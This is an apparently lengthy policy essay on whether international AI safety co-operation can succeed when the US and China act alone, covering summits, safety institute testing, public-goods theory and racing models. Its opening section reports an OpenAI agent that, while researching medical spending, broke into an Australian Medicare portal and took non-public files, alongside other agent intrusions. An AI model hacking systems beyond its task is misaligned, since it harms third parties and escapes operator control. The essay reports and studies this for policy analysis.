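# Whether international co-operation on AI safety can succeed when the largest powers act unilaterally

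## What the question means and who the actors are

International co-operation on AI safety is governments' effort to agree on common measures against the harm that advanced artificial intelligence can do. These measures range from exchanging warnings to accepting limits that foreign inspectors may check. Most discussion concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, most of which are built by companies in the United States and China. Governments have held four summits on AI since 2023 but have agreed on little that is binding. One reason is that a large power can often act alone, whether by staying out of agreements, pressing its own rules on other states, or binding itself before others do. The question is whether common rules can still work when the largest powers act alone.

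One example of the harm came early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, when an AI agent of the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was running this one internally, without the usual safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password and retrieved non-public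 files. OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and the portal holds only aggregate figures, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* The damage was small, but this may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The Australian government did not notice the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, in a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the team emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not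 super-sophisticated" at a parliamentary hearing in October and agreed that it might have stayed undiscovered without the email.

By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents. It rated a July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, as the most severe, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The article also relays press reports that the agents' activity had affected two US government departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In Germany, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a wiki site, which the company confirmed only after Reuters had reported it (Fortune, 2026). Agents from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, have also broken into other organisations' systems, though the company told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for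 cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

### Why one country's rules fall short

A better Australian law would have done little to prevent the June breach. An American company was running the agent for its own training and evaluation, so no Australian official could have tightened the test conditions. The company also held the logs in which the breach was eventually discovered.

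Punishment after the fact is also uncertain. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current Australian law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports the opposite view on the law.

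On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid AI review, and his government plans legislation for 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommends only that officials consider reporting deadlines, and it sets no rule or start date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* overstated the change by saying that AI companies would have to report such incidents immediately.

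Such a law could still achieve something, because OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a reporting duty, and both want Australian customers and good relations with Canberra. A developer that wants nothing from Australia has much less reason to comply, and its agents can reach an Australian server just as easily. The government seems to recognise this limit. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the review link it to Australia's work on a global approach to common standards for reporting safety incidents. Part of the remedy is domestic, since Services Australia could have closed the hole in the portal on its own. But Australia cannot, by itself, govern the conditions under which foreign companies build and test the agents.

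### Where frontier AI is made

Those companies are concentrated in a few countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. Computing power is even more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States held about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025 and China about 15%. Those shares are rough because the data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and both sets of figures predate the systems of 2026.

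Associated Press' more recent *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes the same pattern but gives no figures. American companies are pushing the frontier with the most advanced chips and a fast-growing stock of data centres, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheaper, open-source models and have won customers even among American firms. The American lead is therefore probably easier to see in computing power than in the models people use.

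The United States is therefore the leading state, meaning the one with the most capable AI, and China is the follower, its closest rival. Middle powers are other states with enough wealth, technology or market size to matter, such as Australia. Companies are a different kind of actor. Pilz and colleagues found that private firms owned about 80% of the computing performance in their data, and firms make some important decisions without going through a government. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model had problems staying within the scope of a task. A company's restraint may make everyone safer, but it doesn't bind any government, and the company can reverse it.

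### Three ways for a state to act alone

A state acts unilaterally when, without waiting for agreement, it refuses common rules, imposes its own on others, or restrains itself. These three kinds of action otherwise have little in common.

The United States refused to support global governance of AI in September 2026, when its delegate told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift toward it. The Irish Times contrasts this position with China's declared support for oversight within the UN. The United States also imposes restrictions on other countries through export controls, which are national rules that require a licence to sell or provide listed technology abroad. US-led controls keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers, and China never consented to them.

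The European Union, which acts as a single power here, is the clearest example of restraint. Its AI Act of 2024 imposed duties on developers, including European ones, when neither the United States nor China had promised anything comparable. This restraint proved hard to sustain. The Digital Omnibus later proposed delaying the Act, and the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes that proposal as one sign that Western governments had turned from new regulation toward growth.

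A single measure can belong to two of these forms at once. The EU's AI Act restrains European companies and also imposes rules on American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. Unilateral action is not necessarily hostile to safety. A refusal takes one participant out of any common scheme, but a state that imposes may extract terms that no conference would have produced. A state that restrains itself may show that the burden is bearable, or may simply fall behind.

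### Levels of co-operation

States can work together at several depths, and each asks them to give up more than the one before.

The shallowest level of co-operation is exchange of information. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its exploitation (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said that this interval had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. Such a warning is useful and requires almost nothing of its signatories. The United States and China co-operated at the same level when they agreed in September 2026 on a channel for alerts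 about high-risk incidents.

Shared testing goes well beyond exchanging memoranda and is harder to arrange, because someone must let outsiders handle a commercially or militarily valuable system. Live Science reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has run cyber tests on agents from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and documented unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. No treaty obliges any developer to submit to such tests.

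Common standards come next. States agree on one definition or procedure, such as what counts as an AI incident and how many days a company has to report it, and each applies it under its own law. Had such a standard existed in the summer of 2026, OpenAI would have had a deadline for its email and a designated recipient.

Binding limits require a state to give up something it wants. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described one such limit as a long-term aim, a "speed limit" on AI progress that the United States and China would set together, though he thought it very difficult to achieve. Inspected limits add verification, so that each party can check whether the others comply. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that nobody could verify whether China honoured a commitment on AI, according to the Associated Press. If he is right, governments also have little reason to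 accept uninspected limits, because they could not check whether their rivals complied. By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to neither kind of limit.

### What would count as success

Governments can sign an agreement that makes no one safer. Judging whether co-operation has succeeded therefore requires looking at who takes part, how much the terms change behaviour, whether the parties comply with them, and whether the risk falls.

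*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states keep most of their treaties because many treaties require little more than the parties would have done anyway. It defines the depth of co-operation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it. High compliance with a shallow agreement is therefore poor evidence that co-operation has changed states' behaviour.

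A rough calculation shows how these parts interact. Let *s* be the share of the dangerous activity that falls under an agreement, *d* the cut in that activity which the terms require compared with what would have happened anyway, and *c* the fraction of the promised cut that the parties deliver. The total reduction is then

R = s × d × c.

If every state except the United States and China agreed to halve the riskiest training of frontier models, and all of them kept their word, R would be 0.10 × 0.5 × 1, or 5%, because Pilz and colleagues estimate that these states hold about 10% of the computing power. If only the two leading powers signed, promised a cut of a fifth, and delivered four fifths of it, R would be 0.90 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 14%. If every government agreed to go on doing what it already does, *s* and *c* would both equal 1, but *d* would be zero and so would the reduction. Wide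 membership with weak terms therefore fails the test. The number of signatures is a poor guide to *s* and gives no information about *d*.

The numbers are invented, apart from the shares of computing power. The formula tends to overstate how much an agreement reduces risk, because it leaves out the possibility that activity moves to states outside the agreement and assumes that risk shrinks in proportion to activity, even though a single careless developer is enough to cause some kinds of harm.

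There is still a case for weak agreements. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the meeting of Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026 that a formal accord might be nearly impossible and was not necessary. She said the two leaders needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. On this view, a shallow agreement is a first step. That may well be right, but then the agreement should be judged by what follows it and how soon.

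### The summits from 2023 to 2026

The AI summits offer some evidence on that point, since they began with wide membership and few obligations. In November 2023 Britain gathered governments and companies at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration didn't commit them to any specific action, but both leading powers had signed the same description of the danger.

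Co-operation went somewhat deeper at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including one from China, voluntarily promised to define the level of risk they would regard as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Ten countries, not including China, and the EU also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, which made shared tests feasible.

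The Paris summit of February 2025 broke the pattern. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance had warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A stronger text on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it seems unlikely to have persuaded the United States.

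At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented an American AI Export Program. Under the program, partner countries' leading AI companies could join the American "stack" of chips, models and services. The countries were also offered financing through bodies such as the World Bank, and help using AI in public services from a technology corps within the Peace Corps. The Atlantic Council judges that exports had by then become the administration's main international priority in AI, and adds that allied governments worried about depending on technology that Washington might one day switch off.

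## Which safety tasks need every major power

If the United States or China refuses to co-operate, some kinds of safety work suffer far more than others. A good method for making models safer is useful everywhere, even if only one country paid for it. But an accident that spreads across borders harms careful countries as well as the careless one. Economists have studied both situations, and their distinctions help show which tasks need the leading powers and which ones other states can handle on their own.

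### How separate efforts combine

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists traditionally assumed that the total supply was the sum of what each member of a community provided. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the efforts of three states and *X* is the resulting level of the good, the possibilities are:

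- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- Best shot: X = the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂ and x₃

Suppose three states contribute efforts of 5, 4 and 1. The sum is 10, the best shot (the largest effort) is 5, and the weakest link (the smallest) is 1. If the third state stops contributing, the sum falls to 9, the best shot stays at 5, and the weakest link falls to zero. If the first state stops instead, the sum falls to 5, the best shot falls only to 4, the second state's effort, and the weakest link also falls to zero.

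The economist Scott Barrett applied this distinction to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). His examples include deflecting an asteroid, which one capable country could do for everyone, and eradicating polio, which fails if any country harbours the disease. Slowing climate change lies between the two. Anomaly (2009) observes in a review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their absence to matter.

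Barrett's list also includes international time, which is a matter of pure co-ordination. Every country gains from using the same standard as the others, so one that has adopted it has little reason to leave. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even when no higher authority compels them to.

Hirshleifer concluded that weakest-link tasks are among the easier ones to sustain through voluntary contributions. A participant who slacks on a weakest-link task lowers the result to its own level, so it cannot rely on the efforts of others. On a best-shot task, everyone can hope that someone else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players contributing in turn, and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best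 shot. But a state that doubts the danger, or cares more about speed, may still be content with a low level of safety, and no amount of effort by the others will then raise the minimum.

### Sorting the safety tasks

The table applies these rules to six tasks. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Loss of control means AI systems act in ways people can no longer stop or correct.

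| Task | How efforts combine | Does one absent power defeat it? | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Best shot for the discovery, weakest link for its use | No, if others can do and publish the research | Whether the research needs the most capable models |
| Test methods | Co-ordination | No, but results are harder to compare | Whether states can safely share tests of dangerous abilities |
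| Incident reports | Co-ordination on definitions, then sum | No, but its incidents go uncounted | Which events count |
| Security of model weights | Weakest link among holders of similar models | Yes, if it holds such models | How capable a leaked model must be to matter |
| Prevention of loss of control | Weakest link for a runaway system, sum for smaller accidents | Yes for a runaway system | Whether one system could do worldwide harm |
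| Limits on development | Weakest link if a small lead is decisive, otherwise sum | Yes if a small lead is decisive | How much power the first to arrive would gain |

The difficulty for safety research is access to the most advanced models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their designers intend, depends on advances in AI capabilities. Findings about weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, and capable models could do some of the research themselves. If that is right, a leading state that keeps its models to itself slows everyone's research, though it can still publish useful results.

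Incident reporting requires agreement on what counts as an incident, and the United States has begun to define the term alone. In October 2026 its standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's rules or safeguards. The June breach of the Medicare portal would probably qualify. But the definition treats an action as instructed if an attacker used a planted command to trick the agent into it, so a country that counted incidents by the harm they cause would get a different total.

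Guarding weights is a weakest-link task because a thief needs only one badly protected copy. If a developer publishes its weights, nobody needs to steal them. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, an opinion article by the policy researcher Bharath Reddy in The Indian Express, points out that nobody can monitor or revoke the use of such open models. It adds that Chinese officials have discussed with industry whether to restrict overseas access to advanced models. A leak matters less when the model is well behind what everyone already has, so the table applies the rule only to holders of similar models.

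The last two rows depend on what kind of catastrophe one expects. The dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list include a takeover by a single AI system with the wrong goals and a series of disruptions that gradually weakens societies until they can no longer recover. The least careful developer determines the level of safety against a takeover. With gradual disruption, each state's caution reduces the total damage, so a coalition still does some good without one of the leading powers.

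Whether a limit on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs every major power depends on how much the first state to build it would gain. AGI means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. If the first state to build it could dominate all the others, a single power that stayed out would defeat the limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring that much power. On their view, a limit that only some powers accept may be worth having, although any limit would also need inspection, which a shared test method does not.

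### One careless state among three

A small calculation shows how much the careless state can matter. Three states develop frontier AI, and their yearly risks of a serious cross-border accident are 2%, 2% and 20%, each independent of the others. The chance of a year without an accident is the product of the three chances of safety, so the combined risk is

1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80) = 23.2%.

If the two careful states each halve their risk to 1%, the total falls only to 21.6%. Even if both stopped developing AI, it would be 20%. If the careless state instead cuts its risk to 2%, the total falls to 5.9%. Over ten years at constant risk, the chance of at least one accident is about 93% if no state cuts its risk, 91% if only the careful states do, and 45% if only the careless state does.

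The percentages are invented, and caution in the careful states still has value. Cutting one percentage point from a careful state's risk lowers the total by 0.78 points, not much less than the 0.96 points from the same cut in the careless state. The careless state matters mostly because it has much more risk to cut, and its first improvements are probably easier to make than any other state's.

The most doubtful assumption is that the risks are independent, because developers in different countries use similar methods and may share the same flaws. If the risks overlapped completely, the careful states would have accidents only in years when the careless one did too. The total risk would then be 20%, and the careful states could not lower it through their own precautions, which is the weakest-link rule in its pure form. Whether the risks are independent or overlap completely, a careful state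 may gain more from making its rival safer than from taking further precautions at home.

### What rivals could share

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and notes that the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information. It then looks for AI safety work that rivals could share on similar terms.

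They judge each area by four risks. Joint work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities, or it might help a rival catch up. It might also expose other secrets. For example, studying how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A hostile partner might also use the work for sabotage, such as by hiding a back door in shared software.

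States that share safety methods risk making their rivals' AI more capable, because safety and usefulness often improve together. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers value it as a safety technique, but it also improves the model's performance.

Two areas do best on these criteria. The first is research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. These checks reveal little about how to build a better model, but they still carry some risk. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a partner might build a flaw into the verification tools that let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

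The second is writing shared protocols, which mostly turn existing knowledge into common procedures. These could include a definition of an AI incident and standards for protecting model weights, written so that an outsider could check compliance without seeing the weights. The main danger is that governments or companies steer the standards toward their own interests.

Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations look harder. A shared computing cluster could be used to train dangerous models as well as study safe ones. Evaluators use special techniques to get the best performance from a model, and these can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a model to think step by step improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to create that ability a way to measure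 progress. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid evaluations altogether, and they see less risk in evaluating subjects such as false or biased content.

Their ranking is a reasoned judgement that compares the risks of each area but not the benefits. This omission matters because the protocols that are safest to share may also be the shallowest. The case for verification research is stronger, because it could make deeper agreements possible later. Reddy also ranks test methods higher than Bucknall and colleagues do. He considers them the second most feasible subject for the United States and China, after communication about incidents, and suggests that they could help the two countries agree on a threshold for offensive cyber abilities, one of the subjects where the risk of exposing secrets is greatest. China has at least stated its support for co-operation on evaluation methods,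 in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026.

Some shared science already exists. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign collaborator of American researchers, although Americans working without foreign co-authors still produce most AI safety research. Governments have also sponsored a joint review of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report. Britain's technology department led the interim edition of May 2024, which involved the EU, the UN and 30 countries, including the United States and China. A UN advisory body later recommended a standing scientific panel that would report annually. Such reviews are relatively easy to share because they summarise existing research and leave each government free to choose its own policy. Government pressure for convenient conclusions can still make them less reliable.

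### The network of safety institutes

Governments promised at Seoul to link their national AI safety institutes, and the resulting network is a test of whether technical work can continue when a government refuses political co-operation. The European Commission and public bodies from nine countries, including the United States, launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks.

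The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes soon began testing models together. They held exercises in San Francisco in November 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, and published the results of a third in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). For one of the early exercises, the network reported translating prompts into ten languages and running more than 130,000 cyber security prompts on two open-weight models.

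The third exercise, on AI agents, was the network's largest, but the United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists eight countries and the European Commission as participants. They divided the work. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Britain led those on cyber security, and Kenya contributed new fraud tasks. The British institute's summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, reports that even in the most favourable combinations of model and risk, the agents behaved safely in only about 60–70% of tasks. The figure was about 99% in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks, but the comparison is loose because the models and topics differed. The AI models used as graders also disagreed with human graders in 23% to 28% of cases, so they cannot yet replace people.

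The participants had chosen work they could do without Washington. They mostly used public collections of test tasks, withheld the names of the models and treated the method as more important than the scores. An exercise that required confidential access to unreleased American models would have been a harder test of their independence.

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain took over as co-ordinator and the United States remained a member. The narrower name may have made it easier for the United States to stay, though the official account does not give that reason.

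The technical work continued under the new name. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that by February 2026 the members had agreed that evaluators should state their objectives, explain their methods and report their uncertainty. They had not settled how much to disclose about tests of dangerous abilities, so the problem of leakage arises even among friendly states. In July they completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the United States as a member and describes the guidance as building on a NIST publication. American expertise therefore continued to shape the common method after the United States was absent from the third exercise.

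How long it will do so is uncertain. The American member has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after an executive order required officials to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It still does technical work, and it helped write the October guidance on incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about their independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

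The network's record is encouraging for work on test methods, which can continue even if one member is reluctant. It provides much less evidence about whether rivals can co-operate, because China never joined. None of the network's guidance requires developers to make their models safer.

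## Why states that share a danger still race

Governments can agree on test methods without slowing down their own developers. Holding back is harder, because a state that does so alone may let its rival take the lead. Company heads describe the same problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but called an enforceable agreement very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and asks why co-ordination is so hard when each side would rather slow down together.

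### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory offers two simple models of this situation, which lead to different advice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual case for racing to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in points whose order matters more than their size. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back does better by racing (4 rather than 3), and so does a state that expects its rival to race (2 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

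The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 5 to each state, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. Each state does best by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

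The design of an agreement depends on whether the states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party would gain by breaking its promise, so the agreement needs penalties or rewards large enough to make keeping it the better choice. In a stag hunt, each party wants to keep the agreement as long as the other does, so the main task is to reassure each that the other will.

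### How dangerous racing has to be

A worked example shows what decides between the two games. Two equally matched states compete for a prize worth 1. A state gets nothing if it loses the race or if there is a catastrophe, which harms both. If both hold back, they split the prize evenly and face a 5% risk of catastrophe, so each expects 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. A state that races alone wins with probability 0.9 and faces a catastrophe risk of *p*, so it expects 0.9(1 − *p*). Restraint can hold only if racing alone offers no more than 0.475:

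0.9(1 − p) ≤ 0.475, which means p ≥ 47.2%.

If the risk is below about 47%, each state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. A higher risk makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the risk is 60% whether one state races or both do, and two racing states are equally likely to win. Each expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. A state that holds back while its rival races wins only one time in ten, so it expects 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. Each state therefore still does better by racing if its rival races, and two states that would both rather stop can keep racing indefinitely.

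The table gives the same payoffs at other levels of risk. Its last column shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before restraint becomes the better choice.

| Risk *p* | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.475 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 | No level is enough |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 89% |
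| 60% | 0.475 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 58% |
| 80% | 0.475 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 21% |

Restraint is therefore very fragile when the risk is just above the threshold. At a risk of 50%, a government would need to be almost 90% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

The 47% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a catastrophe is no worse than losing. If each state counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1, equal in size to the prize, the threshold falls to 25%. If each counts it as a loss of 10, the threshold is about 8%. Even then, mutual racing remains an equilibrium as long as the second racer adds nothing to the risk, because a state that drops out gives up its chance of winning without making itself any safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds, using a different model, that when the winner gains a large advantage, the fear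 of coming second leads players to race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

A second racer probably does add to the risk, which weakens the trap. In the original example, where *p* is 60% for a lone racer, mutual racing would stop being an equilibrium if the risk with two racers rose above 92%. The example also treats the states as equals, but a stronger state can demand more in return for its agreement.

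### What rivals know about each other

A developer can also stay in the race and take fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* stands for enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

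In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners. The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. For two teams with full enmity and *µ* = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

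Knowledge can raise the risk of disaster because a leader who knows that a rival is close has a reason to cut safety. With full information, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, *e*. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is complete (*e* = 1), its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. A team that knows only its own capability takes its greatest risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are also weak. Lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to 23% with full information, and from 33% to 19% when each team knows only its own capability. More competitors usually raise the risk, which is 67% for five teams with full enmity and full information.

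This is an uncomfortable result for anyone who hopes that openness will calm a race. But the model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption, so that the better performer is only more likely to win. If two states have net performance *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

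e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6, and more than 99% when *m* is 50.

Openness can therefore lead states to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or to cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. In the main numerical illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m*, which measures how much a small lead helps decide the race, is above 6. Openness is safer at lower values. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's own carelessness adds to the risk.

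The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his country's output of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four, so accurate information might have prevented part of that race. In the case of satellites, accurate information sped up the race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly revealed a small Soviet lead, and the United States, which had treated its own satellite programme as a low priority, launched a satellite four months later. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't measure how much safety either side gave up.

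Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh study the second kind of knowledge in a model of two firms, which they note may also apply to states such as the United States and China. Each firm advances until it stops for good, and the risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm. A firm weighs the growth in its profits against that risk. If another month's progress would raise profits by 3%, the firm continues if that month carries a 2% risk and stops if it carries a 4% risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk overtakes the gain, because either can stop knowing that its rival will follow.

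This reasoning can fail when detection is slow. A firm that stops may wait so long for its rival to notice and follow that stopping isn't worthwhile, and there are then equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Low trust has the same effect when each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust, a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped has a reason to wait and stop second.

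States get less reassurance than these firms do from seeing a rival stop, because a government can restart a programme, whereas the firms cannot start again once they have stopped.

### Whether self-interest could produce a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, makes the strongest claim for restraint, arguing that states could choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant fields, not AI in general, which is how the American government now uses the word.

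In one model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is one, both states lose *C*. The model also includes how far ahead the leading state is and the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence.

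*C* has two thresholds. Above the first, a state pauses if its rival pauses too, which corresponds to the 47% condition in the worked example. Above the second, it pauses even if its rival races. For evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with low technological uncertainty, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of winning. If both governments put the cost below the lower threshold, they race. If both put it above the higher one, they pause without needing to trust each other. If both put it between the two, they are in a stag hunt and pause only if each expects the other to do so.

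Smaller stakes and greater uncertainty make a pause easier. If the loser gets 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner takes everything but the model's measure of technological uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

An unequal race can end with only one state pausing, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. If uncertainty is low, the leading state pauses no matter what its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The follower races no matter what the leader does, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

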